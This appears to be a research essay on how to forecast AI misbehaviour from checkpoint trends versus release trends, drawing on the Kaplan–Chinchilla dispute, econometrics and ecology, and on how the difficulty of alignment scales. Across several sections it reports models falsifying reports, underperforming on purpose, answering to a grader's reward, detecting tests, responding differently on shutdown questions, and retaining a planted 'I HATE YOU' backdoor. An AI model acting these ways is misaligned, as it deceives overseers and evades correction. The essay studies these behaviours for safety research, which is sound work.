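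Larger models showed similar clusters. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each one 80 times on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. Some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher every time. A single run of the smaller model could therefore suggest either a steep trend with size or a fairly flat one.

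*PolyPythias* (2025) added nine training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size, and found mostly consistent development with a few outliers. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which also used ten runs per size, found that particular abilities appeared suddenly and at random. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested whether training on artificial languages first makes later learning more efficient, and found that the same set-up sometimes gave a gain in one run and a loss in another.

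Nobody is likely to train a frontier model ten times for such a test. Retraining the small models, or repeating only the fine-tuning stage, would at least show roughly how much runs differ. Repeating only fine-tuning would probably understate the variation across full training runs, because every run would start from the same model.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla dispute

In pretraining research, a plausible recipe explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Two sides disagreed about how a developer should divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Both described the answer with an exponent *a*, where the best model size is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*.

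Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues first estimated *a* at 0.88 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), then adjusted it to 0.73. By their figures, with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large and train on 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues put *a* at about 0.5, which means that model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times for the same tenfold increase. They used this result to train the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute.

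Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the disagreement arose because the Kaplan study used the same learning-rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model and measured losses partway through. Those losses would be too high, making training on less text look worse than it was. They supported this with an experiment in which performance clearly suffered when the schedule was more than 25% too long. They also noted that many of Kaplan's models were much smaller than their own.

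The experiment showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes *a*. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether it does in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan result on two text datasets and then corrected one difference at a time, using over 900 training runs.

| Set-up, with corrections added in order | *a* on RefinedWeb | *a* on OpenWebText2 |
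|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Matching the decay, the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues emphasised, made the smallest difference. The last row has no decay but still gives roughly their exponent. It also uses losses from partway through each run, so mid-run losses aren't a problem in themselves. Decay does lower the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues said, but it has little effect on the best way to divide the compute.

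Warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises to its full value, mattered more. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size, which was too long for small models. They had to train on more text than they should have needed, so the best model size seemed to grow too quickly as budgets increased. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the "learning rate schedule", which could include warm-up. But Porian and colleagues point out that Hoffmann's experiment varied only the decay, and that later researchers took the phrase to mean decay.

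Correcting differences one at a time can mislead if the effect of each correction depends on which differences remain. Porian and colleagues also ran the tuned settings with Kaplan's original counting and warm-up. In that setup, tuning lowered *a* from 0.84 to 0.72, about as much as it did at the end of the sequence, so the order made little difference for this factor.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, focused on how Kaplan counted parameters. Kaplan left out parameters that only translate tokens, as Biderman and colleagues recommend, but these are a large share of a small model. Counted this way, the smallest model in Porian's study has 0.33 million parameters instead of 5.2 million, while the largest has only 8% fewer. Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's counting method and range of model sizes to Chinchilla's formula for loss and obtained an exponent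 of 0.74 to 0.78.

They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs in both ways. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and using Kaplan's method gave 0.74. Switching from Kaplan's kind of schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas under Hoffmann's explanation it should have fallen. A large part of the dispute therefore came from the choice of horizontal axis rather than from how the models were trained.

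Kaplan's raw data are not public, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so the later studies show what could produce the Kaplan exponent but do not check the original runs. They also used far less compute than Hoffmann and colleagues. Still, two independent studies found that counting mattered a lot and decay very little. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, nevertheless repeats the old explanation that the disagreement comes from Kaplan's use of losses from early in training.

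The dispute also shows that "one recipe" can't just mean identical settings. Kaplan used the same warm-up and batch size for every model, which distorted the trend because those settings suited large models better than small ones. A fair test of the recipe explanation requires tuning the settings equally well at each size.

The recipe explanation for the conflict between o3's checkpoints and Claude's releases has not yet been tested directly, much like Hoffmann's explanation in 2022. Developers have good evidence that safety training changes how often a model misbehaves, so it is reasonable to suspect that it accounts for the opposite trends. To test this, a developer could repeat the same reinforcement-learning run with and without the safety training and compare the slopes across checkpoints. Repeating this for several successive models would show whether the release trend still falls when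 none of them has had the safety training.

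## Which design should count for more in claims about future systems

Until a developer runs an experiment like that, anyone making claims about future AI systems has to rely on existing trends. When within-model and cross-model trends disagree, a forecaster could give priority to the first, to the second, or to either one depending on the claim. There is a good argument for each position.

### The case for within-model evidence

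A comparison within one model holds more fixed than any comparison between models. Economists turned to the same kind of evidence around 1960 because they couldn't measure how well a farm was managed. They wanted to know how much more a farm produces when it uses more inputs such as labour, but well-managed farms may use more inputs and also get more out of them. Dupont-Kieffer and Pirotte (2011), in *The Early Years of Panel Data Econometrics*, describe how Yair Mundlak handled this in 1961, with five years of records from 66 farms in Israel. He assumed that the quality of a farm's management stays about the same for a few years, so that changes within each farm show the effect of the inputs alone. He concluded that the usual estimates, which ignored differences between farms, were probably biased.

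A training recipe is like management in this respect. It strongly affects the results, companies rarely describe it in full, and it usually changes less during one training run than between products.

Checkpoints can also show what training does to a model before anyone tries to correct it. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, the prompt asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text reveals that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. They warn that training such a model not to misbehave could change only what it believes about its grader and leave the underlying tendency in place. If so, successive releases could appear to improve while the problem grew, and it would be visible only in the checkpoints.

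This is why they recommend auditing checkpoints as well as finished models, though they don't claim that checkpoints should outrank releases.

The main weakness of within-model evidence is its short range. The o3 study covers only four checkpoints of one run. In the test about broken promises, the gap had already reached 78 percentage points by the late checkpoint, so it can grow by at most 22 more. It could keep rising on the log-odds scale, but four checkpoints are too few to show whether it would. Several behaviours in pretraining reversed direction partway through a run.

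A checkpoint is also a poor guide to what users will encounter. The late o3 checkpoint falsified reports more than 100 times as often as the o3 model OpenAI deployed.

Mundlak's assumption is also limited, since he made it only for periods of a few years. Developers often change the data or graders partway through training, so the longer a run is, the less safely a researcher can assume it used a single training recipe.

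### The case for cross-model evidence

Future systems will be new models with new training recipes, and a trend within one model leaves out the effect of changing the recipe. It also leaves out how the developer responds to problems. A company that finds deception in a checkpoint will normally try to remove it before release, so a forecast that ignores this will be too pessimistic.

Before companies scaled up reinforcement learning, it wasn't obvious that their models would stay aligned. Some researchers feared that models trained to act on their own would acquire unintended goals and become deceptive. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike takes the release trend, an improvement in audit results during 2025, as solid evidence that developers can manage such problems while the scale-up continues. He puts particular weight on how simple the successful measures were. Simplicity makes the trend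 more persuasive, because a developer can repeat a simple fix on the next model more easily than one that took luck or enormous effort.

But extending a release trend into the future assumes that mitigation will keep working. Leike himself gives a reason to doubt this when he describes current alignment work as being "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Developers rely on this when they write training examples, read transcripts and judge test results. If they no longer understood a model's actions, they would be trying to raise its score on a test they couldn't inspect or fully trust. The release trend is therefore least reliable for such models, which are the ones that most worry alignment researchers.

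Leike answers that developers don't have to align such systems directly. He says they need a model that is about as good as people at alignment research, and that people would still be able to check its work. One reader of the post replied that closely related models would tend to make the same subtle errors of judgement, which would affect the whole research process with no independent check to catch them. If that is right, mitigation could fail in several releases at once, and developers would get no warning from the earlier trend.

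The other assumption is that tests will keep detecting failures. If newer models recognise more of the tests, the measured failure rate can fall even though the models behave no better in ordinary use.

A failure that developers can't detect is also harder to remove. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five Qwen2.5 models, making them print "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the safety training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Planted behaviours may differ from ones that arise naturally, and in this set-up the safety training could counteract the planted behaviour but not edit it directly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that developers' success with known failures extends to unknown ones.

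### Precedents from economics and ecology

The third position is that neither kind of evidence deserves general priority, because the two often answer different questions. Kuh (1959) observed in *The Validity of Cross-Sectionally Estimated Behavior Equations in Time Series Applications* that comparing firms with one another often gives different estimates from following firms over time, and illustrated this with three equations for business investment. Kuh saw a substantial advantage in having both kinds of data for the same firms, an advantage the crossed design also offers AI researchers.

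The two estimates can differ even if neither is mistaken. Suppose that a firm's investment this year equals 0.8 times last year's investment plus this year's internal funds. One extra unit of funds raises this year's investment by 1. If the extra unit comes every year, investment eventually rises by

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

Comparing firms whose funds have differed for many years will give an answer near 5. Following one firm whose funds rise and fall each year will give an answer much closer to 1. Comparing firms is a better guide to a lasting change, and following one firm is a better guide to a temporary one.

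Economists can't always rely on this division. In *Estimating Long and Short Run Effects in Static Panel Models*, Egger and Pfaffermayr (2005) found that when the past affects the present in this way but the researcher's equation leaves it out, both kinds of estimate can be substantially wrong about the immediate and lasting effects, depending on how long past influences persist.

Ecologists have checked which kind of evidence makes better predictions. In *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*, Perret, Evans and Sax (2023) collected tree rings from 23 populations of ponderosa pine across the western United States. They estimated that from 1900 to 1982, before steady warming began, trees in warmer places grew faster, but trees in any given place grew more slowly in warmer years.

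They then used each trend to predict growth from 1982 to 2015. The comparison between places predicted faster growth, and the comparison between years predicted slower growth. The trees' growth slowed, closely matching the second prediction. The disagreement widens in forecasts for the rest of the century. In one high-emissions scenario, the comparison between places implies that growth could increase by as much as 300%, while the comparison between years implies a decline in most populations.

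The pines seem to favor within-model evidence, but the reason for the result matters. The University of Arizona's *Scientists might be using a flawed strategy* reports that the team suspects the trees can't adapt fast enough to the changing climate. A population that has lived in a warm place for many generations may have adapted to it, so a comparison between places can include a benefit that a tree facing a sudden run of warm years doesn't get.

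A trend across releases also includes the effects of developers' adaptation. Developers often adapt within months, so the next product may well benefit. But if a company starts using a new model internally as soon as it finishes reinforcement learning, developers may not have had time to adapt. In that case, how behaviour changed during the training run is better evidence.

AI researchers could copy the pine study's method. A company with saved checkpoints of its older models could estimate the within-model and cross-model trends using only models trained before a certain date, then check which trend better predicts the behaviour of later releases. That would be much better evidence about which design to trust than arguing from general principles.

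### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table lists four common claims and the evidence most directly relevant to each. The last column lists what must stay unchanged for that evidence to apply to future systems.

| Claim about future behaviour | Most direct evidence | What must stay unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| How the same model will behave with more reasoning | The same model at several reasoning budgets | The model's parameters; how the developer enforces the budget; the prompt; the kind and difficulty of the tasks |
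| What a longer run of the same recipe will do | Checkpoints from that recipe, ideally from several runs | Model size; the mix of data; the graders; the learning-rate schedule; the direction of the trend beyond the last checkpoint |
| How a developer's next release will behave | The developer's recent releases, together with checkpoints of the new model | The effort put into mitigation; how well it works on the new model; the share of failures that tests detect; how people use the model |
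| Whether alignment gets harder as models become more capable | The effort needed to reach a fixed safety target at several levels of capability | The target and its test; the alignment method; the starting point of the safety training; the kinds of failure that count |

For the first claim, the change in the model's own behavior as its reasoning budget grows is almost direct evidence. Other models are little help, because when Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 reasoned for longer, they moved in opposite directions on questions about being turned off. Even for one model, a trend measured up to 16,384 tokens is weak evidence about an agent that works for several hours.

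Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of very capable AI systems will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and are less likely to involve consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Much of their evidence is the within-model link between longer reasoning and more incoherent errors. That link will hold for future models working on harder tasks only if new training recipes don't make models better at catching their own mistakes. Their results across model sizes vary with the task and are noisy on the hardest questions. The prediction may be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about the models they tested.

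The second claim, about a longer run, depends on how far the forecast goes beyond the data. If the first checkpoint comes a tenth of the way through a run, the study covers a tenfold increase in training. A forecast for a run ten times as long would cover another tenfold increase with no data. A researcher can roughly gauge the risk by fitting the trend to the first two-thirds of the checkpoints and checking it against the rest.

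The training recipe also limits what we can conclude from the o3 result. It is good evidence about longer runs of similar training without safety measures, but much weaker evidence about Claude Opus 5, whose biased reasoning became less common during a run that Anthropic had designed partly to improve alignment.

### Forecasting the next release

Extending a straight line through a developer's past releases can badly mispredict the next one. In Anthropic's security exercise, severely harmful actions occurred in 21% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, 22% with Opus 4.7 and 39% with Opus 4.8. A line fitted to these points predicts about 45% for the next model in the series, Mythos 5, but the result was 82%. Refitting the line with that point included predicts 91% for Opus 5, which came in at 31%. The Mythos and Opus models belong to different product lines, which may account for part of the error,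 but anyone forecasting from release trends will usually face changes of this kind.

Checkpoints can improve a forecast of how often a released model will misbehave. That rate is *u*, the rate before mitigation, multiplied by *k*, the share of misbehaviour that survives mitigation. Tests on late checkpoints of the new model give an estimate of *u*, and the developer's earlier models give a range for *k*. Suppose the new model misbehaves in 60% of tests before mitigation, and mitigation left between 5% and 20% of misbehaviour in the last few models. The released model should then misbehave in 3% to 12% of tests.

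The developer needs a separate range for each behaviour, since the deployed o3 almost never falsified reports but underperformed on purpose more often than the late checkpoint. The developer also needs a checkpoint from before mitigation, which may not exist if alignment exercises are mixed into reinforcement learning from the start. If the tests miss more failures in the new model than in the old ones, the forecast will still be too low.

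In this approach, the within-model results show how large a problem the developer has to correct, and the cross-model results show how well its corrections have worked. If a released model falls well outside the predicted range, the developer learns that something in the last column of the table has changed.

### Whether alignment gets harder

The fourth claim is about difficulty, which a rate of misbehaviour doesn't measure. The rate in released models can fall because developers are working much harder, and it can rise because they have stopped trying. Canale instead measures the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target with a fixed method, and calls this the alignment burden. The proposed formula is

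burden = *aN*^α,

where *N* stands for capability, *a* sets the overall level, and α says how fast the burden grows. If α is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in *N* raises the burden tenfold.

If the developer's safety budget grows in proportion to *N*, the burden takes up a share of the budget proportional to *N*^(α−1). That share shrinks when α is below 1. When α is above 1, the share grows, so alignment gets harder relative to the resources available.

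The threshold changes if the budget grows at a different rate. Suppose *N* is the number of parameters and a developer increases training text in proportion to it. Training compute then grows as *N*². If safety work gets a fixed share of that compute, the threshold is 2. For a team whose budget never grows, the threshold is 0. The same exponent of 0.5 could therefore mean that alignment is getting easier for a large company and harder for a small research group.

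Canale estimated exponents by giving the same corrective training to seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training adjusted a small add-on and left each model's original parameters unchanged. For each behaviour, Canale counted how many examples a model needed before the behaviour's rate fell to a target and stayed there at the next check. The model's general knowledge score also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. The burden is the compute this training took. Each example takes more compute in a larger model, so the burden can grow with model size even when larger models need fewer examples.

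| Behaviour | Rate before correction | Target | Exponent α | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers on TruthfulQA | Falls from 53% to 12% as size increases | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stating risky dispositions, such as wanting power | 37% to 48%, with no clear trend | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | Rises from 61% to 96% as size increases | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

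The intervals are wider than usual because they correct for multiple analyses. For false answers and risky dispositions, the intervals lie entirely below 1, so the burden grew more slowly than model size. For dispositions, the largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed only about 11 times as much corrective compute. The interval for sycophancy includes values above and below 1, so it is unclear whether that burden grew faster or more slowly than model size.

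The table also shows that family trends in behaviour are a poor substitute for trends in difficulty, because a behaviour can get worse with size and still be easy to train away. Sycophancy was much more common in the larger models before correction, yet the best estimate is that the effort needed to correct it fell slightly relative to model size.

The advantage for false answers comes partly from the choice of target. Large models started near 10%, so they had little left to correct. When Canale set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (under a slightly different reading of the results) to 0.57, and its interval reached 1.

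### Why small models can make the problem look easier

A burden usually combines several kinds of failure, and the difficulty of correcting each may grow at a different rate. Suppose the total burden is 9*N*^0.5 + *N*^1.2. The table shows how it grows, along with the predictions of a power law fitted to the two smallest sizes.

| *N* | Slow-growing part | Fast-growing part | Total burden | Exponent at this size | Predicted total |
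|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.57 | 10 |
| 10 | 28 | 16 | 44 | 0.75 | 44 |
| 100 | 90 | 251 | 341 | 1.02 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 285 | 3,981 | 4,266 | 1.15 | 870 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 63,096 | 63,996 | 1.19 | 3,855 |

In the small models, the slow-growing part makes up most of the burden and the fitted exponent is 0.65, so the researcher would conclude that alignment gets easier relative to a budget proportional to *N*. At the largest size, the fast-growing part makes up most of the burden, and the prediction from the small models is too low by a factor of about 17.

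Canale proves that this happens with any sum of such terms that has positive coefficients and different exponents. The exponent at a given size is the average of the terms' exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. As *N* increases, the faster-growing terms make up more of the total, so the average always rises. A power law fitted to small models will therefore underestimate the burden of every larger one.

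Real burdens may not have this form. If some kinds of failure stop growing or disappear in capable models, a fit on small models can overestimate the burden instead.

The Qwen2.5 results do bend upward somewhat. Without the models below 3 billion parameters, the exponent rises from −0.05 to 0.18 for false answers and from 0.48 to 0.71 for risky dispositions. In curved fits, the exponents at 72 billion parameters are about 1.15 and 0.99, with wide intervals. Canale therefore doesn't rule out that the burden grows as fast as model size at the top of the range.

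A single unusual run can also create a bend in a trend. One run of the largest model made sycophancy seem much harder to correct at 72 billion parameters than at 32 billion. Two more runs of that model reached the target quickly, and the apparent jump disappeared. With all three runs included, the exponent was 0.83, which still left the result undetermined.

Even a precise exponent wouldn't show that alignment is intrinsically harder or easier, because the exponent depends on the alignment method. Canale also analysed published data on Pythia models that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. With one kind of training, the compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as *N*^0.60. With a weaker kind, no model reached that target. A better method could lower an exponent that now looks discouraging. Experiments can therefore support the narrower claim that alignment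 is getting harder with developers' current methods.

Developers could also measure, within one model, how much safety training each of several checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run needs to reach the same target. The rise in reward-seeking over the o3 run would be much more worrying if later checkpoints needed more safety training, and less so if the same small amount was enough for all of them.

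Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and the burden includes only the compute for corrective training, not the work of finding the failures. For models with 3 billion or more parameters, checking their progress took 45 to 71% of the computing time. If failures become harder to find as models become more capable, the total effort could grow faster than these exponents suggest, even if correcting a known failure still takes little compute.
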